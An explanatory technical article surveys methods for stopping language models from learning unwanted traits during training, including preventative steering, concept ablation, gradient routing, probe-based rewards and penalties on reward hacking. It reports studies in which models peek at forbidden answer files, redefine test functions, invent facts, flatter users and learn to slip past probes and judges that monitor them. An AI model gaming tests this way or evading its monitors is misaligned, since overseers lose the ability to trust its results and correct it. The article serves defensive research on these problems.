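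The same study tested several ways to keep such lessons out, starting with lessons the researchers had planted. They altered the answers to 5% of the prompts in both the supervised and the DPO data so that Llama-3.1-8B would learn a trait such as formality, overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins. The model trained to mention goblins did so in about half of its answers to a standard set of test questions. Four interventions reduced the planted traits: deleting the tokens that expressed the trait, steering towards the trait during training, asking for the trait in the prompt during training, and subtracting a concept score from the reward. Deleting tokens worked less well for broad traits such as overconfidence, which can run through a whole answer, than for goblins, which depend on particular words.

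Traits that came with the real data were harder to separate from one another. DPO on Dolci increased bold text, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules and tables, and targeting one of these usually reduced the others too. A linear probe for bold text behaved like a general formatting detector. SAE features were more selective but reduced the targeted trait less, probably because the SAE had split bold text into several features for different contexts.

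The researchers studied the weakened refusals in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Filtering could stop the DPO data from weakening refusals, but could not teach the model to refuse more than the data supported. Changing the reward was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Asking for the unwanted trait in the prompt gave no consistent benefit, and the researchers left it out of the reported results.

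The narrow problems mostly persisted. In four cases, including the physics flattery, the best intervention reduced the behaviour on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. After the researchers filtered out the matching DPO examples, the model still became more inclined to write fan fiction on questionable subjects, one of the four behaviours. The earlier supervised data contained a much larger group of similar examples, so the model probably had the tendency before DPO, and other DPO examples may have strengthened it. Fel and colleagues describe a harder case, in which sycophancy comes from the aggregate structure of the preference data and changing the data alone did not stop it.

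### Supplying the trait during training

Preventative steering leaves the training examples in place. Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in their work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. Each vector is the difference between the mean activations on two sets of answers, one that a language model wrote when told to show the trait and one that it wrote when told not to. During fine-tuning, the developer adds a multiple of the trait's vector to the activations at one layer, for every token, and stops adding it after training.

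A model with one weight shows how this works. Suppose the training examples call for a trait level of 1:

trait level during training = w + ε

loss = ½(w + ε − 1)²

Here w is what the model has learned and ε is the strength of the added vector. The gradient for w is w + ε − 1, so training brings w to 1 − ε. Without steering, w rises from 0 to 1, and the model acquires the whole trait. With ε = 1, the gradient is zero from the start and w stays at 0. With ε = 2, the added vector supplies more of the trait than the training data contain, so training lowers w to −1, and the model shows less of the trait than it did before training once the developer removes the vector.

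*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026), a study by Goodfire and researchers from the MATS programme, tested the method most thoroughly on an "evil" persona in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers fine-tuned the model on answers that recommended manipulation and cruelty. A second language model then rated its answers to 20 open-ended questions from 0 to 100. On the more extreme data, ordinary fine-tuning gave a score of 91.7, and preventative steering with ε = 2 reduced it to 33.3. On milder data, the score fell from 34.3 to 1.3.

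The score depended heavily on the strength of the vector. On the extreme data, it fell from 63.3 at ε = 1 to 2.8 at ε = 9. Stronger steering also interfered with harmless lessons. The researchers tested this by rewriting every training answer in capital letters. The ordinary model then used capitals for 99.4% of its text, compared with 50.8% at ε = 2. At ε of 3 or more, the model largely failed to learn to use capitals. A developer using this method therefore needs to measure what else the model has stopped learning.

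Other results from the study match the one-weight model. In that model, the initial loss is lowest at ε = 1, where the gradient also changes sign. In Qwen, both happened near ε = 0.75. Past that point, the vector raised the loss and training moved the model away from the trait. This can undo earlier learning. When the researchers continued training a model that already had the evil persona, training with steering left its score 61 points lower than ordinary training on the same data. The vector's direction also matters, since a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place.

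The closest alternative is inoculation prompting, which replaces the vector with an instruction to show the trait and removes that instruction after training. In Grant and colleagues' main test, inoculation prompting scored 31.6, protecting about as well as the vector, but it did much less to reduce a trait the model already had.

Preventative steering can also fail. It lowered the score for hallucination (making up facts) only from 99.3 to 86.0 in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 99.2 to 98.5 in the smaller Qwen3-4B. In Qwen3-4B, the gradient already pointed away from the hallucination direction without an added vector, so steering had nothing to reverse. Grant and colleagues suggest measuring this gradient before training, as a check that takes little compute. This check would not have predicted the failure in Qwen2.5-7B, where the gradient reversed strongly but steering still gave little protection.

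Their test for the evil persona can also miss some of the trait. Much of what remained after steering disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) differed from the one used in training. The model had partly tied the trait to its training context, so a developer who tests only in new contexts could underestimate what it learned.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found similarly partial protection in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, an audit with no authors from Goodfire. Fine-tuning on data with sycophancy or hallucination raised the trait to 89–100%. With the strongest vector they tried, 28–76% of the sycophancy measure and 70–95% of the hallucination measure remained, depending on the model.

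Their main concern was refusals. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering against hallucination reduced successful attacks on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, from 72.3% to 4.4%, although most of the hallucination remained. Training on the hallucination data had probably weakened the model's refusals, and steering may have counteracted this. Steering against sycophancy gave mixed results. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59% on one benchmark and fell from 67% to 61% on another. Scores for general knowledge and coherence hardly changed, so checking only those would have missed these shifts. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller ones are uncertain.

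In DPO, the developer must also choose which of the two answers to steer. Bhalla and colleagues wanted to strengthen refusals and first applied the refusal direction to the chosen answers, but training made the model less responsive to that direction. Steering towards refusal on the rejected answers worked better. Some of those answers were refusals that the data taught the model to avoid, and the vector accounted for them in advance.

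### Removing the concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the opposite of preventative steering. It removes the concept from the activations while the model trains, with the same subtraction as in the earlier two-activation example. If v is the concept direction, rescaled to length 1, this is:

edited activation = activation − (activation · v) × v

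Later layers receive only the edited activations. Backpropagation passes through the same subtraction, so earlier layers get no gradient that would train them to write along v. This approach works for several directions at once. After fine-tuning, the developer stops editing the activations.

Whether removing a direction protects the model depends on what other ways the model has to fit the training data. If the data consist of reckless advice about extreme sports, a model could fit them by becoming generally malicious or by becoming reckless only about sports. Removing a direction for malice makes the first solution harder to reach and leaves the second available. But if every training answer contains pirate speech, the model has to produce pirate speech to predict the text, so when one direction is removed, training pushes the model to use another.

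*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares ablation with other methods in nine experiments at the Center on Long-Term Risk. In each experiment, the training data taught both a wanted trait and an unwanted one. One experiment used reckless sports advice translated into French. The researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French without developing emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad advice makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Testing for both traits is stricter than measuring misalignment alone, because a method could pass the misalignment test by preventing the model from learning anything.

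On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting struck a better balance than ablation did between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one. The comparison was slightly biased towards them, because in the four experiments on emergent misalignment the researchers reported the best of several versions of each, but only one version of ablation. The confidence intervals were also wide, and the methods ranked differently in different experiments.

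### Why deleting the gradient component fails

A simpler method leaves the activations alone and deletes only the part of the gradient along the concept direction v. This works when the features are fixed and training changes only the weights applied to them. Each training step then moves those weights by a multiple of the feature vector. If the developer removes the component along v from every step, the weights' component along v never changes, and neither does the model's response to that direction. The model can still learn to rely on another feature instead, as the essay scorer did with length.

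In a deep network, the features are themselves the product of earlier layers, which are also training. Suppose an earlier layer can express pirate speech in two ways, with strength a along the first direction and strength b along the second. A later layer adds them:

pirate speech in the output = a + b

Both a and b start at 0, the target output is 1, and the first direction is the concept direction. Ordinary training raises a and b to 0.5 each. If the developer deletes the gradient along the first direction, a stays at 0, but the output is still too low, so training continues to raise b until it reaches 1. The model then talks like a pirate as much as it would after ordinary training, but a monitor that reads the first direction detects no pirate speech.

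Ablation fails here for the same reason. It sets the first direction to zero, and training then raises b to make up the difference. Preventative steering avoids this by adding 1 along the first direction, which immediately brings the output to 1 and removes the error that would otherwise have raised either strength. This fits Goodfire's general advice not to fight gradient descent.

Grant and colleagues tested the deletion on their evil data. They removed the component of the gradient along the evil direction, at every layer and for every token, and trained for one epoch (a single pass through the data). The model scored 89.6, compared with 90.0 without the intervention. The experiment does not establish how the model still learned the trait. Training may have used a different direction, or it may have moved the activations along the original one indirectly, because the same weights produce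 many directions at once.

Reversing the component, so that it always pushed against the trait, lowered the score to 0.5. The example with two strengths suggests why this is hard to sustain. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step lowers a by 0.1 and raises b by 0.1. The output stays at 0, so neither the error nor the steps shrink. After 100 steps, a is −10 and b is 10. In the experiment, training for more than one epoch likewise pushed the activations far along the direction, and the model's answers became incoherent.

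### Confining the lesson to parameters that can be removed

If a model will learn an unwanted lesson from its training data, a developer can still choose which part of the network stores it. *Gradient Routing* (2024), by Cloud and colleagues, describes how to do this with masks. The model processes every example normally, but during backpropagation a mask multiplies the gradient by 1 where the example may change the model and by 0 where it may not. For instance, training on documents about dangerous biology could update only a reserved set of parameters. The developer deletes those parameters after training, which ideally removes the knowledge too.

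Filtering out the same documents would be simpler, but filters miss some. Suppose a + b now measures a dangerous skill and a is the reserved region. Nine of every ten dangerous documents carry the correct label and update only a. The tenth has no label and updates both. Since a receives ten updates for every one to b, training ends with a at about 0.91 and b at about 0.09. Deleting a removes most of the skill. With filtering, the unlabeled tenth are the only dangerous documents the model trains on, but with enough repetitions a + b still reaches 1, and there is no separate region to delete.

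In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Jones and Anil (2025) tested Selective Gradient Masking, an improved version of gradient routing, with deliberately imperfect labels. They tried to remove one language from a model trained on synthetic bilingual text, and biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. In both cases, their method gave a better balance between forgetting the target and keeping everything else than filtering or an earlier form of gradient routing did. They present it as a pretraining technique, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuning, where the model often already has the unwanted ability in parameters not reserved for it.

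Riché and colleagues combined removable parameters with the idea behind preventative steering. They trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter, on data that showed only the unwanted trait. They then froze this adapter, attached it to the model, and trained a second adapter on the real task. The first adapter already supplied the trait, so training put less pressure on the second to learn it. After training, they discarded the first adapter and kept the second.

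The method also worked for abilities that the model did not have before training, which a prompt cannot supply. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on French text written in a letter-shifting cipher, aiming to teach it French but not the cipher. The training data contained no French in plain spelling. With all three versions of the method, the model learned to write French but did not reliably learn the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed to stop the model from learning the cipher.

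The basic version also left fewer accidental triggers than inoculation prompting. After inoculation prompting, prompts that resembled the training instruction could bring back the unwanted trait, even if they included an instruction not to show it. Versions that kept more of the wanted trait generally suppressed the unwanted one less and left more of these triggers.

### How visible the behaviour must be in the data

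Filtering and swapping work only when individual examples teach the unwanted behaviour. They suit OLMo 2's mislabelled pairs, but help little when each example contributes only slightly or when the model learned the behaviour at an earlier stage. Gradient routing also needs labelled examples, although it can tolerate some labelling mistakes.

Developers can use preventative steering and ablation without finding the training examples responsible for the unwanted trait. The direction can come from separate data made for the purpose, as can the trait adapter that Riché and colleagues used. The developer still has to know which trait to look for. Preventative steering also requires training data that push the model towards the trait, because the added vector works by supplying a shift that the model would otherwise learn from those data.

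Some errors come from correct data. Suppose a language model answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 because it treats them like software versions or Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Filtering out text about versions and verses would remove correct information. The developer could instead fine-tune the model on decimal comparisons while ablating the direction for version and verse numbers. Place value explains the correct answers just as well, so the model can learn to use that instead. The developer would then need to check that the model can still order software versions correctly.

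## Rewarding a model on its internal signals

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training, so a developer cannot search them for unwanted lessons beforehand. The developer can instead use a probe to score each answer as it appears. The probe computes the score from the model's activations for that answer, and training adds the score to the reward or subtracts it.

Researchers have used such scores to reward something that takes a lot of work to check, such as whether a claim about a historical figure is true. They have also used them to penalise reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend, for example by rewriting the tests that grade its program. Fel and colleagues call this expression shaping, because the score limits how much of a concept appears in the model's outputs or activations.

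### The two parts of the gradient

In its simplest form, the reward becomes

new reward = task reward − λ × (concept score, summed over the answer's tokens)

where λ is again the strength of the penalty. A developer can also use the average or the highest score in the answer.

Training can lower this penalty by two routes. Suppose a model gives one of two answers to a prompt, an honest one with a concept score of 0 or a hack with a score of s. If it hacks with probability p, then

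average penalty = p × s

gradient of the average penalty = s × (gradient of p) + p × (gradient of s)

If p is 0.5 and s is 2, the average penalty is 1. Training could halve it by lowering p to 0.25, so that the model hacks half as often, or by lowering s to 1, which changes the probe's reading but not how often the model hacks.

The term with the gradient of p is the ordinary policy gradient of reinforcement learning. It treats the score as fixed and makes heavily penalised answers less likely. The term with the gradient of s exists only if backpropagation passes through the probe into the activations it reads. A developer can remove that term by detaching the score, or treating it as a constant when computing the gradient.

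Even when s is detached, it changes during training because the probe reads the current model, whose activations shift with every update. Hacks that happen to score low earn more reward than other hacks, and the updates that make these hacks more likely can also move the activations away from what the probe detects.

The developer can prevent this by running the finished text through a frozen copy of the original model and applying the probe there. The same text then always gets the same score, so the model in training can change its score only by writing something different. It may still learn to write text that misleads the probe, and running a second model on every answer takes extra compute.

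### RLFR: rewards for correcting false claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire used a frozen copy to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter language model from Google. They call their method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). A stronger model with web search can check whether a claim is true, but checking every claim this way during reinforcement learning would be slow and expensive. Instead, they used such a checker to label a set of examples and trained probes to imitate it.

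The examples came from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemma answered them, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the checkable claims and searched the web for evidence. The researchers also had Gemini grade Gemma's attempts to repair its mistakes. They trained four probes on these labels:

1. The localisation probe marks which tokens make up a single claim.
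2. The classification probe reads the activations across that claim and estimates the probability that it is false.
3. The retraction probe grades attempts to withdraw a false claim.
4. The correction probe grades attempts to replace a false claim with a true one.

When the classification probe flags a claim, the system prompts the model, in a separate context, to maintain, retract or correct it. If an answer gives the wrong birth year, a good retraction identifies the year as unreliable, and a good correction also gives the right year. The retraction or correction probe, run on the frozen copy, then scores the response. The full reward multiplies this score by the original Gemma's two ratings of the response, for legibility and for staying on topic. Retracting is easier than correcting, so the researchers adjusted the rewards during training to keep corrections and retractions at a ratio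 of 60 to 40.

Goodfire's blog post on the same work, *Features as Rewards*, puts the cost of about 360 training steps at roughly $2,500. The paper gives a higher figure of $3,818 just for computing the rewards in the first 300 steps. It estimates that scoring those steps using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000, or 90 times as much. This comparison covers only scoring during training, not the added cost of the Gemini labels used to build the probes.

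Hallucinations fell by 58% on 999 held-out test prompts, but only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model itself. Without the probes, the trained model would therefore make about 90 false claims for every 100 made by the original.

Another 35 points came from context. The system inserts corrections and retractions into the answer while the model is still writing it, and the rest of the answer then contains fewer false claims. One likely reason is that the model no longer builds on its earlier mistake. Much of this effect does not depend on the training, since context also gave a 24.9% reduction with the original Gemma when the system inserted its corrections in the same way.

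The remaining 12.5 points came directly from repairing false claims, after subtracting new errors the repairs introduced. For each flagged claim, the model wrote 32 candidate responses. The system took a majority vote on whether to correct or retract, then chose the candidate with the highest probe score. Reaching the 58% figure therefore requires running the probes and generating 32 candidates per flagged claim whenever someone uses the model.

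When the repairs were not inserted into the answer, the total reduction was 31%. Prasad and colleagues describe this as comparable to the reduction the original model achieved with the monitoring probes and inserted repairs. So about half of the headline reduction seems to have been achievable without reinforcement learning.

Detection was the main limit, as the monitoring probes caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims. Of the claims they caught, the system corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the rest, so it successfully handled about a third of all false claims.

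The researchers also checked whether the model had become less useful. It made about 63 claims per answer before and after training, although inserting repairs reduced this to 59. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks moved by one point or less, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

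Gemini also graded the main result, using much the same prompts and tools that had produced the probes' training labels. If Gemini consistently mistook some kind of false claim for a true one, the probes would learn that mistake and the evaluation would not detect it. The researchers audited the labels by hand, which reduces this concern but is not a substitute for testing with an independent grader.

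### Countdown and chess

RLFR rewards a behaviour that is hard to check. Fel and colleagues used an internal score against a hack that the task reward favoured. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The prompt gave the model an interval containing the target. A separate file held the exact number, and the instructions told the model not to open it. Solving the problem on attempt n earned

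reward = 0.8 + 0.2/n

and failing earned nothing. Opening the file therefore paid, because it saved the model from wasted attempts.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer each prompt several times, in this case 32, and makes the answers with above-average reward more likely. The researchers took the highest concept score in each answer and measured how many standard deviations it lay above the average for the group of 32. They subtracted up to 0.4 times this number from the answer's reward.

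Suppose that in one answer the model opens the file and solves the problem at once, with a concept score 1.5 standard deviations above average. At full strength, the penalty reduces the reward for that answer from 1 to 0.4. The reward for an honest answer that succeeds on the third attempt, with a score half a standard deviation below average, rises from 0.87 to 1.07. An honest failure with the same concept score gets 0.2. Opening the file now earns less than solving the problem honestly but still more than failing honestly, so the penalty works only if the model can find some honest solutions.

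Ordinary GRPO raised the rate of peeking at the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. A penalty along a random direction did not prevent this. With a penalty along a concept direction, peeking almost disappeared within about ten updates, and the model came to solve 96–98% of problems without peeking. These figures are averages over three runs.

This measure can overstate how often the model solved the task honestly, because the target was always the lowest number in the interval. A model that learned to exploit this pattern would count as honest as long as it didn't open the file.

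Filtering out the answers that opened the file worked in only one of three runs. Removing an example does not teach the opposite behaviour, as with the mislabelled pairs in OLMo 2. The other baselines were ordinary GRPO and the random direction. A fixed penalty for opening the file would have been a stronger baseline, since it needs only a few lines of code and no probe.

The researchers then gave the trained models 512 chess puzzles without any further training. A forbidden file again contained the solution.

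| Model | Puzzles where it peeked | Puzzles it solved without peeking |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary GRPO on Countdown | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty read from the current model | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty read from a frozen model | at most 0.4% | 71% |

So the models had learned something more general than avoiding one file name. Fel and colleagues take the last row as a reason to prefer a frozen reader. But their frozen reader was a different, larger model (Qwen3.6-35B), so its size may explain part of the advantage.

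In this experiment, the penalty suppressed peeking whether or not gradients passed through the probe, but letting them through made the original probe much less reliable afterwards.

### When the internal score is the whole reward

In Countdown, the task reward still defined the model's goal. Fel and colleagues also trained models without a task reward. They used harmful prompts and rewarded the models only for a low harmfulness score, adding a KL term to limit drift. The models were Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose tendency to refuse had been removed.

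A difference-of-means direction on a frozen copy reduced harmfulness scores (0 to 1) on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, from about 0.7 to 0.01 in both models. An earlier method by Libon and colleagues, which sends gradients through a probe on the current model, reached 0.16 and 0.19.

The lower scores came with more refusals of harmless requests. On safe prompts that were not used to choose the final models, the original Mistral answered 91%. It answered 67% after training with the frozen reward and 91% after training with the earlier method. Llama went from 89% to 81% with the frozen reward and 86% with the earlier method. Fel and colleagues describe the side effect as a few more refusals, which seems too mild for the Mistral result. Each setting had only one training run.

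Longer training made the problem worse. The answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the harmfulness direction scored as safe. The frozen copy kept the meaning of the score fixed, but the model could still learn to produce any text that scored well, including useless text.

### Why the same kind of penalty can fail

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) got much less encouraging results with penalties on reward hacking. They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems, with ten runs for each method. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests. The model could also pass by defining its own version of the function that ran the tests.

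The researchers trained their probe on other kinds of data, since a developer who didn't know about the loophole would have to do the same. The probe read the current model, and no gradient passed through the probe. When it flagged an answer, training subtracted a penalty from the reward. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, as did most runs that used a language model as the judge.

The researchers then tested artificial monitors, which used the correct labels but gave the wrong verdict on a fixed share of answers chosen at random. One with only 70% accuracy matched or beat the real probe and judge, although both had been at least that accurate before training. Training could not exploit random mistakes because they have no pattern, but the real monitors missed particular kinds of hack, which training then made more common.

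The size of the honest reward also mattered. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time and a penalty of 3, a hack earns 3.5 when it escapes and 0.5 when the monitor catches it:

average reward for hacking = 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt earns an average of 0.5 for compiling, plus 3 times the probability of solving the problem, minus 0.3 for false alarms. Wong and colleagues put the solve rate at about 35% when hacking usually starts, which gives an average of about 1.25. At a solve rate of 20%, the average falls to 0.8, and a model would earn as much by hacking as by making an honest attempt. Qwen3-4B solved about 20% of the LeetCode problems at the start of training.

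Easier problems should therefore make reward hacking less common, and they did. Without a monitor, 60% of runs ended in reward hacking on a dataset where the model initially solved 49% of the problems, compared with 100% on the original dataset.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed the same effect within single training runs. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with about 4 and 3 billion parameters, on similar LeetCode problems with a similar loophole. In the first ten or so steps, the models often rewrote the tests but included checks that their own programs then failed. They tried to solve the problems again but rarely succeeded, and after about 25 steps they returned to hacking, with tests that always passed. When the researchers limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, the models returned to hacking sooner.

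This may explain much of the difference between LeetCode and Countdown. The Countdown models solved nearly every problem by the end of training, so honest answers could quickly receive more reward than penalised hacks. The experiments also differed in the probe's training data, the form of the penalty and the length of training, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

### Changing the reward before GRPO compares answers

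Wu and Tang's remedy, advantage modification, reduces the reward of suspicious answers before GRPO compares them with the rest of the group. To find a direction for taking shortcuts, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. In one pair, one sentence describes a worker who closes support tickets without fixing the problem, and the other describes a worker who fixes it properly. They computed the direction as the difference of means over 60 pairs and checked it on the other 20. The direction separated hacks from other answers with an AUROC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style performed near chance.

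They expressed each answer's score as a number of standard deviations above the group's average, z, and changed the reward only when z was positive. They tried two formulas:

additive version: new reward = reward − α × z

multiplicative version: new reward = reward × (1 − α × σ(z))

Here α is the strength, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) rises from 0.5 towards 1 as z increases.

For a successful hack with a reward of 3.5 and z = 1, the multiplicative version with α = 1 reduces the reward to 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest program that compiles but fails the tests. With α = 2, the multiplicative version reduces the hack's reward to −1.62, and the additive version reduces it to 1.5. The hack rates for Phi-4-mini only partly match these figures. As expected, raising α from 1 to 2 in the multiplicative version lowered the rate from 84.0% to 24.9%. But the additive version with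 α = 2 gave a rate of 64.8%, lower than the multiplicative version with α = 1, even though it leaves more reward for a hack at z = 1. This may be because the order of the rewards reverses for hacks that stand out more. At z = 2, the additive version with α = 2 leaves −0.5, and the multiplicative version with α = 1 leaves 0.42.

The table shows hack rates with access to the tests, and the share of LeetCode problems solved without that access. Both versions of advantage modification use α = 2.

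| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacked | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacked | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole, no intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction removed while the model generates | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Additive advantage modification | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplicative advantage modification | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
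| No loophole during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The multiplicative version also reduced hacking in Qwen3-4B, from 79.0% to 18.1%, and in Qwen3-8B, from 75.2% to 16.0%. In Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, it did not fully restore the results of training without the loophole. The formula may contribute to the lost performance, because at α = 2 an honest solution with a score just above average loses nearly all of its reward.

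Comparing scores within a group has another weakness, which the Countdown penalty shares. If every answer in a group is a hack, some still score below average and escape the penalty. GRPO would reinforce the hacks that the direction detects least well. Such a penalty should therefore work best early in training, while most groups still contain honest answers.

### Changing how training uses the monitor

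Wong and colleagues found that a stronger penalty suppressed hacking more often but also increased the training pressure to defeat the probe. Doubling a penalty that grew with the probe's score made 40% of runs degenerate into incorrect answers. Screening is an alternative that excludes flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. Screening with a probe stopped the model's representations from shifting away from the probe, though the model could still learn hacks that the probe had missed from the start.

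The researchers combined screening with easier problems and a lower threshold for flagging answers, and tried this on two other tasks. In a medical chat task, the faulty reward gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The original probe penalty had no effect, but the improved design reduced how often the model agreed with wrong diagnoses by 22.4 percentage points, while accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

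In the other task, the model wrote short biographies, and the reward encouraged it to invent facts. The improved probe design lowered hacking by only 9 points, while an improved design with a more capable language-model judge lowered it by 86.2 points. The probe had detected 68% of hallucinations in its training data but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to hack the reward.

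RLFR had better results with probes for hallucination, and differences in set-up may explain why. It rewarded the repair of individual claims and had no competing reward for adding more facts. It also trained its probes on Gemma's own answers to the same kind of question, while Wong and colleagues used data from other sources. In their coding task, Wong and colleagues likewise found that a probe worked much better after training on examples of the actual hack. Those examples came from earlier runs in which the model had been free to hack, so a developer would have to let the hacking happen before training such a probe.

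### When a developer needs a probe

Many of the hacks in these experiments are visible in the output. A program can detect that a model opened a forbidden file or redefined a test function. If a faulty grader accepts a wrong number printed in the prompt, a string comparison can catch a model that copies it. A probe can at best match such checks, and it takes more work and makes errors that the model may learn to exploit during training. Removing the loophole is better than detecting its use. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler than their method, and they present the loophole as a way to study hacking under controlled conditions.

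A probe is more useful when the developer knows what kind of behaviour to discourage but not what form it will take. Wu and Tang's direction came from sentences about other subjects and still detected rewritten tests. One of the directions in the Countdown experiment came from examples of honest and dishonest software engineering. A rule about file names or functions could not have transferred to a different subject in this way.

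A language-model judge is the more serious competitor because it can also recognise unfamiliar hacks. In Wu and Tang's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked a general question about whether an answer exploited the evaluator, and it came within 9 percentage points of their best method. On the biography task, the judge did much better. RLFR had a larger advantage because its alternatives were either very expensive or weak. Choosing the best of 256 candidate repairs by Gemma's own verbal ratings worked nearly 15 percentage points worse than choosing with the probes.

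A developer can also use a concept direction without training on it. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios through Representation Engineering*, studied Qwen3.5-27B on programming tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, which a model could pass only by cheating. Reinforcement learning on such tasks would have no honest successes to reward. The researchers instead limited how far the activations could extend along a hacking direction while the model worked:

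edited activation = activation − max(0, activation · v − τ) × v

Here v is the hacking direction and τ is a threshold. If τ is 3, an activation that extends 5 units along v is cut to 3, and one that extends 1 unit is unchanged. Meek and colleagues report that this significantly reduced hacking without a correspondingly significant loss of ability, and the directions also worked on tasks outside programming. They avoided training against the probe because a capable model could learn to evade it. The weights still contain the tendency to hack, so the developer has to apply the limit every time the model runs.

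## Penalising a model for relying on a concept

A penalty on reward hacking limits how much a concept appears in a model's behaviour, while other rules limit what a model may base a decision on. An employer may accept that a screening model detects an applicant's gender, since names and career histories often reveal it, but the model must not use it in scoring. Reading the output is not enough to tell whether the model follows this rule. A second model can detect that a résumé mentions gender, but not whether a different gender would have changed the score, because that depends on the screening model's computation.

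Fel and colleagues call this second property reliance and note that it can vary separately from expression. To refuse a request for help with a weapon, a language model has to rely on recognising harm, although its answer contains nothing harmful. Conversely, the screener is allowed to represent gender clearly as long as its score does not depend on it. Deleting gender from the activations would also enforce this rule, but it would remove information that other parts of the model may need.

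### The penalty and three ways to compute it

The developer first divides the model at a chosen layer. The part below it, the encoder, turns the input into activations. The part above it, the readout, turns the activations into a score, such as the screener's rating. An attribution is a number that measures how much this score depends on the concept direction v for one example. Training then minimises

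loss = task loss + λ × average of attribution²

Because of the square, the penalty counts reliance in either direction, and examples where the concept raises the score cannot cancel those where it lowers the score.

Fel and colleagues tested seven attributions. Three of them show the main differences:

gradient: slope of the score along v

gradient × input: slope of the score along v × (activation · v)

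shuffle: score after replacing (activation · v) with another example's value − original score

Suppose one résumé's activation has a value of 3 along the gender direction, and the score rises by 0.2 for each unit. The gradient attribution is 0.2, and gradient × input is 0.6. If another applicant's activation has a value of −2, swapping in that value changes the activation by −5 units along the direction and changes a linear score by −1. If training reduces the slope to zero, all three attributions become zero, even though the first résumé's activation still has a value of 3 along the gender direction.

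The attributions can disagree when the readout is nonlinear. For example, a résumé screener might add one point whenever the gender value is above zero. At a value of 3, small changes to the value don't affect the score, so the first two attributions are zero, but swapping the value to −2 lowers the score by one point. Shuffle is informative only if the swap changes gender and leaves the rest of the résumé intact. Gradient × input can fall for an unwanted reason, because the encoder can shrink the activation along v without the readout learning to ignore it.

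The two slope-based penalties require the derivative of a derivative, because the training update depends on how each parameter affects the slope. Standard software computes this with a second backward pass, which takes a few lines of code and some extra computation at each step.

### Why any positive λ works on the essay scorer

In the model that scores essays from skill and style, the slope of the score along style is simply w₂. The gradient penalty therefore gives

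loss = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + λ × w₂²

Without the penalty, every pair of weights that adds up to 1 had a loss of zero. With it, (0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 0.25λ and (0.8, 0.2) has a loss of 0.04λ. For any λ above zero, only (1, 0) still has a loss of zero.

Training does take longer when λ is smaller. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the style weight eventually shrinks by a factor of ten about every 60 steps. With λ = 0.01, the weights first go to roughly (0.5, 0.5), as before, and the style weight then takes about 2,300 steps to shrink by each factor of ten. A developer who stopped training early would wrongly conclude that the penalty had failed.

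Gradient × input gives the same loss here, because style equals 1 in every training case. Shuffle gives no penalty, because swapping one essay's style for another's replaces 1 with 1. Shuffle only works for a concept that varies between examples, as the backgrounds in the bird pictures do.

Fel and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear readouts on fixed activations. If the concept varies and one of the best solutions to the task does not use it, then all their penalties select the same solutions for every positive λ. The penalties differ only in scale, which matters when a developer switches between them. For example, if (activation · v)² averages 9, the gradient × input penalty with λ = 0.1 is as strong as the gradient penalty with λ = 0.9.

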